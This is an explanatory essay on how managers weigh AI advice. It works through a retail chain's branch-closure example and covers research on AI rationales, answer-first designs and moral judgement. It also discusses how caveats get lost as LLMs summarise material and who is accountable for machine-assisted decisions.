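Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations did not improve the screeners' decisions, which the researchers judged by comparing them with those of an expert panel. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that screeners did better with either kind of AI advice than with none, but no better with a rationale than with a recommendation alone. A newer version of the research, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI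 explanations may do more harm than good*, found instead that only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and that rationales led people to reject substantially more entries that the panel would have passed.

A single rate of agreement hides the problem here too. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, puts agreement with the AI at 54% among people who had not seen its recommendation and at roughly 75% with either kind of advice. The agreement rate alone would have given little reason to prefer one kind to the other.

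An LLM's rationale is a poor guide partly because the model writes it by the same process as its recommendation, so the stated reasons may not describe what led to the recommendation. Suppose the chain's LLM advises closing the branch because "footfall in the town has dropped and the rent is above the market rate". This gives the manager two claims she can check, which is useful. But even if both are true, she still doesn't know whether closing follows from them, or what the model left out.

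Convincing explanations don't always increase agreement, though. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which LLMs turned the technical output of forecasting models into stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the output alone in at least 90% of cases, and often understood the models better, but were no more likely to agree with them. Unlike GPT-4's rationales, these stories were based on a calculation of what had driven the forecast. If the chain wants reasons for the 0.35, it should get them from the statistical model's calculations.

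The panel's verdicts are also opinions. Nobody knows which of the rejected entries would have worked, and an unconventional project that the panel liked may have been a bad idea. Still, wrongful rejections deserve particular attention in early screening, because a rejected entry gets no second look. In a check for fraudulent invoices, where a second person examines every invoice the first one rejects, a tool that made staff more willing to reject might be welcome.

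The rationales affected experts and the other screeners in much the same way. Léonard Boussioux, who co-led the research, says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but mostly ended up agreeing, and that the AI did not speed up the evaluation. By contrast, MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its own screening tool halved the time needed for more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Reviewing them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. Reviewers with that little time per application can't check much of a rationale.

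### What executives report about themselves

A survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, suggests that managers and executives are more willing than other staff to defer to AI. In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 34.8% of managers, 32.8% of executives and 16.3% of staff without managerial duties said they trusted AI more than their own judgement. The small gap between managers and executives could easily be chance, since the survey included only 503 executives, but the gap between those two groups and other staff is unlikely to be.

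Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that executives were more likely than workers to say they always or usually check AI output before using it (81% to 71%), but were also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, thinks executives worry less that they will lose their jobs over a mistake. He also points out that AI is good at summaries, which leaders need, and weaker on the specific problems their staff deal with. The survey can't confirm either explanation.

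These figures don't establish that a third of managers follow AI too readily, because the survey measured stated trust, and people can say they trust a machine without acting on its advice. The survey also left out everyone who doesn't use AI at work. Some of the managers may be right to trust AI. In the venture tournament, a manager who trusted the best model's ranking over her own would have shown good judgement. To find out whether managers trust AI too much, a survey would need to compare their trust with how accurate they and their software are.

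### Recording a view first

The area manager could write down her own forecast before she sees the model's. The clearest benefit is that the chain can then tell when the advice changed her mind. Suppose her first answers matched the model's in 58 of the 80 cases where it was right and in 8 of the 20 where it was wrong. Alone, she would have been right about 58 + 12 = 70 branches. If she never abandoned an answer the model shared, the advice moved her to the right answer in 71 − 58 = 13 cases and to the wrong one in 14 − 8 = 6, which gives

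70 + 13 − 6 = 77

Of the 14 bad recommendations she followed, eight only confirmed a mistake she had already made. Telling her to be more sceptical of the software would do little to prevent mistakes like those eight, and she needs better information about the branches instead.

Some evidence suggests that answering first also improves decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that withheld the advice until they had answered. Together, these reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a firm that lets staff choose their own software may lose the benefit. Answering first also takes time, and a manager who has written down 0.60 may defend it against a better forecast.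 It does not guarantee protection against bad advice either, as the executives in the Nvidia experiment had all made private forecasts before they asked ChatGPT.

A trial at the University of Stavanger uses an answer-first procedure to test whether good advice makes people more likely to accept bad advice later. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, gave one group of leaders helpful AI advice on two cases, the valuation of a warehouse and the assessment of a job candidate, while another group worked through the same cases without AI. Both groups then answered a third case and received misleading advice on it. In this case, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model that a competitor has since beaten. The advice urges the company to protect its investment by spending another $10 million on a commercial launch, although forecasts suggest the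 launch would lose money. This advice is misleading because the company cannot recover the $90 million whatever it does, so that spending should not affect the decision.

Rønning finished collecting data on 1 September with 102 eligible leaders, about half the target, and had posted no results by 6 November. With about 50 leaders in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference in the share who end up choosing the launch, around 28 percentage points or more. Because both groups answer the third case before seeing the advice, the results won't show whether answering first helps.

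### "Look here" and "do this"

Software can also point out that a decision matters without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches in chess, where computers are far better than people and the quality of a move is easy to measure. About 300 players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries played full games. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it only flagged such moments as critical, which they call an attention signal. The players also played some games without help.

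Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals produced the best moves when they appeared, but on the following moves, without the AI, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals helped less with the critical move, but players then thought harder and also played better afterwards. For expert players, an attention signal gave over 70% of the benefit of an action signal. Novices gained less, presumably because knowing that a move matters doesn't help much if they can't find a good one.

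An area manager who accepts software's recommendation to close a branch without working through the case is poorly prepared for the decisions that follow, such as which staff to transfer and how to respond to an offer from the landlord. If the software instead alerted her that Saturday sales had dropped by a third, she would have to look for the cause first. This would take her an afternoon, and an inexperienced manager might not find the cause. When there is no time to investigate, as when a freezer is warming up, the software should just give staff an instruction to move the stock.

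The advice in the chess games was almost always right, so action signals had their side effects even without bad advice. Business software makes more mistakes, which strengthens the case for attention signals, since a manager who investigates may notice that the alarm was false. But a manager who gets used to waiting for attention signals may stop looking at the branches that the software hasn't flagged.

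### A copilot with set routes

A general chatbot answers a manager's questions in whatever order she asks them. If she opens with "should we close this branch?", she gets a recommendation and a fluent case for it before she has formed a view. The chain could instead build a copilot, an assistant for a particular kind of work, that handles each type of request in a set way. It would send a question about the branch's chance of recovery to the statistical model, then ask for the manager's own estimate before showing her the answer. If she requested options, it would first ask about the aim and the constraints. For routine stock orders, it would give a recommendation directly.

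The attraction is that nobody has to remember the right procedure on a busy day. But somebody has to write the routes and keep them up to date, and a request sent along the wrong one may get a poor answer without the manager noticing. If she asks about "the branch's prospects" but means the repair workshop, the statistical model's forecast won't answer her question. She also loses the freedom to explore, and might go back to the general chatbot on her phone. The chain should therefore randomly assign managers to the copilot or the chatbot, and compare their rates of reliance and the time they take.

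### The price of checking

All these designs depend on managers continuing to check, which gets harder as the software improves. If a proper check takes half an hour, a manager who catches every error finds one every two and a half hours on average when one recommendation in five is wrong, but only one every 25 hours when one in fifty is wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people consistently vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Some firms might then rationally prefer less reliable software because it keeps their staff engaged.

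That seems wasteful for the chain, since it can choose which forecasts its managers check. A forecast of 0.38 needs to be out by only 0.02 to change the decision about a branch, while a forecast of 0.05 would have to be badly wrong. The area manager could thoroughly check the forecasts near 0.40 and review a few of the others at random, so that the directors still find out if the model starts making confident mistakes.

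## Judging the moral and social questions that data do not settle

However carefully the area manager checks the forecast of 0.35, she can't learn from it what the chain owes the people who work at the branch. The earlier calculation included only money, and closing the branch came out ahead by an expected 50,000. Suppose the directors now decide that sparing the staff and the town is worth 100,000.

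Write m for this moral weight. If staying open secures it whether or not trade recovers, the gain from recovery rises from 600,000 to 700,000 and the loss from failure shrinks from 400,000 to 300,000. The threshold becomes

(L − m) / (G + L) = 300,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.30

With the same forecast of 0.35, staying open is now better by an expected 50,000. The recommendation to close contained no error of forecasting or arithmetic, but it was based on an objective that left out something the directors care about.

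No company record contains the 100,000. The chain's files may show how long staff from other closed branches took to find work, and a map shows how far customers would have to travel to the next shop. These facts help the directors judge how much harm a closure would do, but not how much of the chain's money they should give up to prevent it. An LLM can propose a figure, but it remains a suggestion until the directors adopt it.

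The directors may not need an exact figure. Closing was ahead by 50,000, so any value above that for the harm of closing reverses the recommendation. Leaving aside the effect on the town, if 12 people work at the branch, the directors can ask whether saving each job is worth more than about 4,200. That is still a moral question, but it is easier to answer than coming up with a figure from nothing.

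The sum also rests on an unstated assumption about timing. If the branch stays open and fails anyway, the staff lose their jobs a year or two later. A director who thinks this delay spares them no harm would count the 100,000 only if trade recovers. The threshold is then 400,000 / 1,100,000, or 0.36, and closing is still better by an expected 15,000. Two directors can therefore agree on the 100,000 but disagree about whether to close the branch. They could ask the staff what two more years of work would mean to them.

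### Four difficulties behind the missing number

The directors face four difficulties, and solving one does not solve the others. A single figure for "the staff and the town" obscures this by making it look as if the calculation lacked only one entry.

Managers have to decide whose interests count in the objective. Closing the branch would hurt its staff and older customers, but it would help the independent grocer across the road, and the money saved might pay for new jobs at a growing branch elsewhere. Company law gives limited guidance. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that India's Companies Act requires directors to serve the company, its employees, its shareholders, the community and the environment, without ranking them. Directors have to resolve conflicts case by case, and it isn't clear whether "employees" means only current ones.

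An LLM's advice on a closure reflects some answer to this, and the answer varies by supplier. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, gave five models a questionnaire on business ethics 100 times each. The table shows the models' average agreement with two of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Model | Being ethical is the most important thing a firm can do | If shareholders are unhappy, nothing else matters |
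|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0 | 7.4 |

DeepSeek and Llama agreed with both statements, which can't both be true, so their ratings hardly amount to a position on whose interests count. The researchers had also told the models to answer without giving reasons. The ratings changed a good deal when the prompt described the company's culture. Models agreed least that responsibility and profit are compatible when playing an employee of a competitive, results-driven firm, and most when playing an employee of a family-like one. These answers date from August 2025 and newer models may respond differently, but the chain should assume that a sentence about its culture in the standing instructions can influence the advice.

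Other harms are hard to measure in money. Suppose the directors can't say whether keeping the town's last shop is better or worse than spending 100,000 on safer loading bays at the warehouse. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding 1,000 to the loading bays would make them the better choice. Usually, though, the directors remain as unsure as before. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this as the mark of options that have no common measure of value. Any figure the directors then put on the shop records their choice rather than a value that already existed.

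Programmers can still build a common scale for weighing duties against each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics. A professional ethicist worked through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly it bore on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which response was right. The software then found a rule that reproduced her verdicts and applied it to new cases. The scale therefore reflected only her judgement, and because the software needed one definite answer per training case, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

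Promises and relationships can matter apart from their results. Imagine that the branch's staff accepted a pay freeze two years ago because the chain promised to keep the branch open until next December. Closing in June would save 60,000. An LLM might estimate that breaking the promise would cost 20,000 in resignations and harder pay talks, and so recommend June. The staff would reply that the chain owes them what it promised, and their objection would have some force even if nobody outside the branch heard about the broken promise. Some moral philosophers hold that promises matter only through their effects, including effects on trust, so a complete enough forecast would include everything relevant to the decision. Directors who disagree should treat the promise as a limit on their options rather than as another cost to weigh against the savings.

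The people affected also need reasons. Staff can't respond to "The model gave the branch 0.35", but if they are told "The rent goes up by 40,000 in March, and takings haven't covered wages since spring", they can offer shorter opening hours or point out that roadworks kept customers away until July. An LLM can draft the second explanation as easily as a manager can, but Hill notes that producing an explanation on request is different from holding a position in which others can judge one's conduct and demand a remedy.

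### The case for keeping this judgement human

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, and that some tasks should stay with people however capable computers become. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum objected to the question because it assumed that only knowledge mattered.

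The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *Reckoning and Judgment*. Reckoning is the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel, including those running today's deep learning systems. Judgement, in the University of Toronto's summary of his 2019 book, means dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that Smith did not think more computing power would turn reckoning into judgement, because the obstacle is how algorithms relate to the world. A model can calculate that closing saves 50,000 even though nothing in the town matters to it.

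Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, apply Smith's distinction to management. They argue that reckoning can include values only as fixed inputs that somebody chose beforehand. People who exercise judgement work out which values are at stake while they examine the situation, using imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. Moser and colleagues see judgement in the governments that kept questioning their data and weighing the social costs of each measure during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reckoning in those that let figures such as the reproduction number determine what they did.

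They are sceptical of attempts to make AI "responsible" by programming values into it, because this requires restating a moral question in a form that software can compute, and by then it is no longer a matter of judgement. Training a system on public surveys doesn't help either, because what most people prefer may not be right. They also reject the idea that facts and values can be cleanly separated. The branch example partly supports them, since the directors couldn't set the moral weight without asking how a delay would help the staff. Even so, separating the two as far as possible showed the directors exactly what they disagreed about.

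The claim about fixed inputs fits the statistical model better than it fits an LLM. An LLM given the staff's letters may raise a concern that nobody had listed. In *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2021), den Hond and Moser argue that AI systems can change people's morality even when their output is free of error and bias, because the way people make decisions shapes the norms they later apply. If every branch review had a box for "community value, 0 to 10", managers might after a few years ask what score a town has and stop asking what it needs. The paper's own examples are fitness trackers that reduce health to a set of readings, and children who learned to talk to voice assistants in a tone their parents found rude. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how far it has affected managers.

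Lindebaum and three other colleagues have since developed a theory of how AI affects managers' practical wisdom, or phronesis, which is the sense of what to do that people acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with others. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* summarises the theory. For example, an area manager who has sat through a closure meeting knows what frightened people ask first and which reassurances make them angry. Managers under heavy time pressure may use an LLM as a shortcut and miss such lessons. Managers who know they will have to justify a decision may benefit from the same tool, because they must supply the reasons it can't give. The theory is specific enough to test, but the team did not measure either effect.

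### The case for letting the machine in

Managers are often worse judges than these accounts suggest. A director whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to undervalue the town, and an area manager whose friends work at the branch has a reason to overvalue it. Both may be unaware of their bias. In the hiring study described earlier, managers who more often overrode the test hired people who left sooner. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this line of thought the "Awful Human Argument". They consider it far too optimistic about machines when the decision concerns people, and they think it is also far too optimistic to hope that people and machines will correct each other. But managers still have the biases that prompt the argument.

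An explicit weight also lets others challenge the trade-off. Once the directors have written down 100,000, the staff can say it is too low and the shareholders can say it is too high. Anyone can also compare it with earlier decisions. Suppose the chain closed another 12-person branch last year to save an expected 30,000. If it now keeps this one open at an expected cost of 50,000, someone should explain why this town deserved more. Without figures, each decision might have sounded reasonable by itself. Directors can invent a weight to justify what they already wanted, so they should set it before they see the forecast.

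LLMs can also give moral advice that impresses people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Participants found GPT-4's evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), although they could often recognise GPT-4's writing by its lack of emotion. In an experiment by Dillion and colleagues (2025), an LLM's advice rivalled a professional ethicist's in perceived moral expertise.

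High ratings show that advice sounds good, but they are weaker evidence of its quality than they seem. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, after ChatGPT advised them for or against it. The advice swayed their answers whether or not it came with an argument. If people accept a conclusion as readily without reasons as with them, they are probably not judging the quality of the reasons.

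*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) offers better evidence because it compares LLMs with philosophers. It uses MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form analyses covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one answer, so they asked the models to write checklists too. On 100 cases, the checklists of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

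The models also raised considerations that the philosophers had left out, 2.26 times as often as the reverse. This ratio overstates the models' advantage, because much of the difference comes from points about presentation and caution, such as whether an analysis suggests practical steps or admits uncertainty. The counts were nearly equal for consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, where the models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330. The philosophers were more likely to be the only ones to raise effects specific to the case, such as what a choice would do to someone's career.

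The test seems lenient, since even Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' points. The main considerations in a written dilemma may be common knowledge, or a long checklist may match most responses. Either way, the chain can reasonably use an LLM to check whether its directors have overlooked a consideration. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't establish whether a model's final recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

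Real files are also messier than written dilemmas. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that LLMs generally outperformed non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, but they warn that such tests probably overestimate the models, because whoever writes a vignette has already picked out the facts that matter. In a real file, the promise to the branch's staff might be one sentence in a two-year-old email, among 200 pages about shelving and rent. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study in which incidental emotional details shifted LLMs' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

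### Ability and standing

Some of these arguments are about ability, or how well a person or machine can work out what to do, while others are about standing, or whether either has the right to make the choice for the people it affects. Improving the models can address only the arguments about ability.

The doubts about messy files and irrelevant details concern ability, as do the complaint that managers are biased and, for the most part, the claim that software needs its values fixed in advance. Any of these could change within a year or two. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a harder version of the question by distinguishing moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning in familiar cases and go wrong in a new one. Researchers can investigate this too,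 for instance by checking whether a model answers related cases consistently, although no test so far settles it. A model's makers can also make it less willing to carry out unethical instructions.

Weizenbaum's argument is mainly about standing, since he said that some tasks were unsuitable for computers regardless of what the machines could do. Véliz (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. She compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. In her view, a being that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it, and so can't be a moral agent. If she is right, a model could write the perfect letter to the staff and score higher on an ethics test, and still be unable to take responsibility for closing their branch. Smith's argument is harder to classify, because commitment to the world might be an ability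 that some future machine could have, though none of the systems he considered had it.

When people disagree about a moral question, they can dispute who has the right to decide it even if nobody doubts the machine. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats such disagreement as a problem of both moral justification and political legitimacy. Even if an LLM's weight of 100,000 were shown to be the best available estimate, a shareholder who thinks the figure should be zero could still ask why it binds the company. The directors could answer that they chose it and that shareholders can vote them out, but saying that the model calculated it would not answer the question. The staff could also ask why the directors' choice binds them, since they didn't elect the directors. Human judgement alone therefore doesn't make a decision legitimate, and the chain has reason to consult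 the staff whether or not it uses AI.

The worry that AI will dull managers' own moral sense is separate from doubts about whether AI has the ability or standing to make moral judgements. Better models would not remove this worry and might make it worse, because managers would have less reason to think for themselves.

### How people receive decisions made by machines

Whether staff accept a machine's decision may depend on how fair they think it is, which may in turn depend on the type of decision. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an online experiment in which participants read about a management decision made by either an algorithm or a human manager. They found the two equally fair and trustworthy when the decision was about assigning work or setting schedules, but they found the algorithm less fair and felt worse about its decision when it was hiring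 someone or evaluating their performance. They thought the algorithm lacked intuition, and some found it dehumanising to be assessed by a machine.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments on personnel decisions and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organisational setting. People rated an algorithm's decision as less fair than an identical decision by a person, because they assumed that the algorithm had ignored context and anything hard to quantify. This matters for decisions about pay and dismissal, where employees often feel that the figures omit part of their work. A chain's decisions might seem fairer if it explained which circumstances it had considered and let staff add others, though the experiments don't show by how much.

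These studies predate ChatGPT, and an LLM that discusses someone's circumstances in plain language may make a different impression than a score does. A newer paper, *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, still predicts that people will hesitate to entrust moral decisions to AI if they believe it can't fully think and feel. People may also react differently to advice than to decisions. Aharoni's participants admired moral evaluations that had no effect on them, whereas an employee who learns that software chose her for redundancy has much more at stake.

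Complaints from workplaces suggest that acceptance of automated scheduling has limits. An opinion column in The Spokesman-Review describes fast-food workers who object to schedules that follow predicted demand instead of regular hours, and truck drivers who say their employers use AI tracking tools to spy on them. A column can't show how common these complaints are, but their difference from the laboratory findings makes sense, because people who only read about a schedule don't have to arrange childcare around it.

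None of this evidence establishes which decisions are fair, because people may dislike an unbiased algorithm and trust a prejudiced manager. The chain still has to take these reactions into account, since staff who think a closure was unfair may leave early or stop cooperating with the transfer of stock.

### The pull towards control

AI may also influence which solutions managers propose. In an experiment that Geleilate and Humberd (2024) describe in MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery business, where drivers were turning off a phone app that tracked speeding, hard braking and phone use. The drivers said the app was invasive and sometimes inaccurate, gave them no chance to explain, and added to the stress of tight deadlines. But the company needed the data for safety reports.

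Each participant proposed three solutions. One group had to consult ChatGPT first, and the other could use only its own reflections and experience. Those who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras, bringing in outside auditors or encouraging drivers to report one another. The other group more often suggested listening to the drivers, negotiating over conditions or reassessing workloads.

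ChatGPT's suggestions don't fully explain this. Even when it proposed more humane measures, participants favoured control more than the comparison group did. Geleilate and Humberd suggest that using the tool put people in a detached, analytical frame of mind and made technological solutions seem appropriate. It may also have made the drivers seem more distant and let managers feel less responsible for the outcome.

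The groups' instructions may also explain the result, because telling people to draw on their own experience may remind them what it feels like to have a bad boss. A third group that consulted a textbook or a search engine would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of consulting any outside source. The participants were students, and they worked on a single invented case. Because the case was about a monitoring app, more monitoring may have seemed an obvious answer. Control is also not always wrong. A driver who speeds while using a phone endangers other people, and the firm may have to stop him whatever he thinks of the app.

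Still, the experiment gives managers reason to watch for AI-assisted lists that lean towards cameras, bag searches and sales targets when takings at the branch are falling and stock is going missing. The cause of the losses might be that two people are doing the work of four and nobody has time to check deliveries. The manager could most easily find this out by spending a morning in the stockroom.

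### Questions to ask before accepting an option that affects people

Before accepting a machine-generated option, the directors could ask themselves and the area manager these questions. An LLM can help prepare the answers, but it can't adopt any of them on the chain's behalf. The next task is to decide who will be accountable for the choice.

1. **Who bears the cost, and did the objective include them?** The directors should list the groups and then read the prompt to see which of them it mentioned.
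2. **How large would the moral weight have to be to change the recommendation?** Here the answer is 50,000 if staying open helps the staff in any event, and about 143,000 if it helps them only when trade recovers.
3. **Would we use the same weight at another branch?** If not, someone should state the difference between the two towns.
4. **Does the option break a promise?** The chain's files may be incomplete, so a manager should ask the staff and their representatives as well.
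5. **What do the people affected know that the file leaves out?** They should have the chance to say so while the answer can still change the decision.
6. **Does the option change people's behaviour when the fault lies in their conditions?** If every option on the list adds monitoring or penalties, the managers should look for one that changes the workload, the schedule or the equipment.
7. **Could a director give the reason to the staff in person?** If the only honest explanation is that the software recommended it, the directors don't yet have a reason to close the branch.

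## Making a named person answerable for the decision

A page from a 1979 IBM training course stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The page now circulates widely online. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a 2017 tweet. Nobody can check the original because a flood destroyed the paper copy in 2019 and IBM's archivists could not find another.

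Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to people who can question it and impose consequences. A computer can't owe anyone that duty, and it has no job or reputation to lose. IBM concluded in 1979 that a computer must therefore never make a management decision, but this follows only if whatever makes a decision must also answer for it. Firms had already dropped that assumption by letting computers reorder stock by formula while managers answered for the results. The fact that computers can't be held accountable supports a weaker conclusion, that somebody must be answerable for every decision a computer makes.

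In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes even the first sentence. He argues that punishing people is only a clumsy way to improve their behaviour, and that a company can monitor and reprogram a computer far more thoroughly than it can an employee. He is right that computers are easier to correct, but somebody has to notice the fault and have a reason to fix it. Retraining the retail chain's model also does nothing for staff who have already lost their jobs. They need a person who can explain the closure and repair whatever harm can still be repaired.

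### Approval without control

By the time a proposed branch closure reaches the directors, the statistical model may have picked the branch for review, an LLM may have cut twelve options to three, and the board paper may already recommend closing. The directors can refuse, but they would have to work out for themselves what had been left out. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is the effective control that comes from initiative and information. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) applies much the same distinction to AI, and recommends that firms record what a system ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result.

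People can also lack real authority for reasons that have little to do with software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories that determined what support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists obstacles including heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidance. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because each one drew attention from their superiors, whereas advisers who followed the algorithm did not have to explain themselves.

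### How a caveat disappears

Hill's 2026 paper on executive judgement offers a theory of how an approver can lose control even when everyone does their job well. An analyst makes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Each step shortens or rewords the material, and a condition that matters may drop out. In Hill's example, the analyst finds with moderate confidence that Option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

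Hill calls this loss of qualifications, such as assumptions, uncertainty, the source of a claim, and dissent, "qualification attrition". It results in a "formation–authorisation gap" between what someone needs to know to commit the organisation on good grounds and what the approver can find, understand and challenge.

Suppose that bridge repairs have diverted traffic away from the struggling branch for eighteen months. The analyst notices that the statistical model has no data on the repairs and therefore produced its figure of 0.35 as if the fall in sales were lasting.

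| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note | "0.35 if the fall is permanent, but about 0.45 if the bridge repairs caused much of it. The two look equally likely to me." |
| LLM summary | "The model forecasts a 35% chance of recovery, although bridge repairs may have affected sales." |
| Manager's briefing | "On current trends, the branch has a 35% chance of recovery." |
| Board paper | "The branch is unlikely to recover. We recommend closure." |

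None of these sentences is false, since 35% is indeed unlikely. But the closure threshold is 0.40, and the caveat straddles it. Leaving aside any moral weight for the jobs, keeping the branch open loses an expected 50,000 at 0.35 and gains

0.45 × 600,000 − 0.55 × 400,000 = 50,000

at 0.45. If the two explanations are equally likely, the average forecast is 0.40, exactly at the threshold.

Learning which explanation is right would be worth 25,000 on average to the directors, because half the time they would keep the branch and gain 50,000, and half the time they would close it, which counts as zero. The chain could find out by counting customers once the bridge reopens, but directors who read only the board paper wouldn't know there was anything to check.

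A process can lose many caveats even when each step looks careful. If each of the three rewritings independently has an 80% chance of keeping a given caveat, that caveat reaches the directors only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

A short summary can still keep what matters. "35%, or 45% if the bridge was to blame" does so in fewer words than the analyst's note, while a forty-page report could bury the same point in an appendix. Hill also accepts that caveats went missing long before AI, but he expects AI to make the problem worse by adding more intermediate documents, faster, each of which looks complete.

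Hill's theory has not been tested. He predicts that losing caveats widens the gap even when every contributor is competent, and that a wider gap leads to more poorly grounded decisions even when the analysis is equally good. He also expects independent challenge to preserve caveats better than more output built on the same assumptions, and narrowing the gap to help more than adding another signature. Researchers could test the theory by giving executives the same analysis with and without its caveats. Hill says that if his two concepts explain nothing beyond the ordinary quality of a decision process, the theory should count only as a useful synthesis of earlier work.

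Studies of AI summaries support the first step. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models changed the degree of certainty in up to 75% of the texts they reworded, and that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In a medical task, this tendency grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth rewording. Prompts reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

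*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity, turned a past result into a present fact, or turned a description into a recommendation. The last of these changes also happened between the analyst's note and the board paper. The odds of such a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies, rather than simply asking for a summary, nearly doubled the odds. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the choice of model matters, but all ten models are now old.

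Changing a model's settings is no easy fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the output's randomness to zero. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is nearly the same setting, increased the distortion of certainty. The studies measured different things, so both results may be right.

Summaries may be especially likely to drop doubts that were spoken. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty survived better. If minutes of meetings do the same, they may leave out the area manager's "I'm not sure, people did seem to be coming back", even though they would have kept a formal phrase such as "subject to confirmation".

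### The person nearest the machine

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

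*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to explain how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

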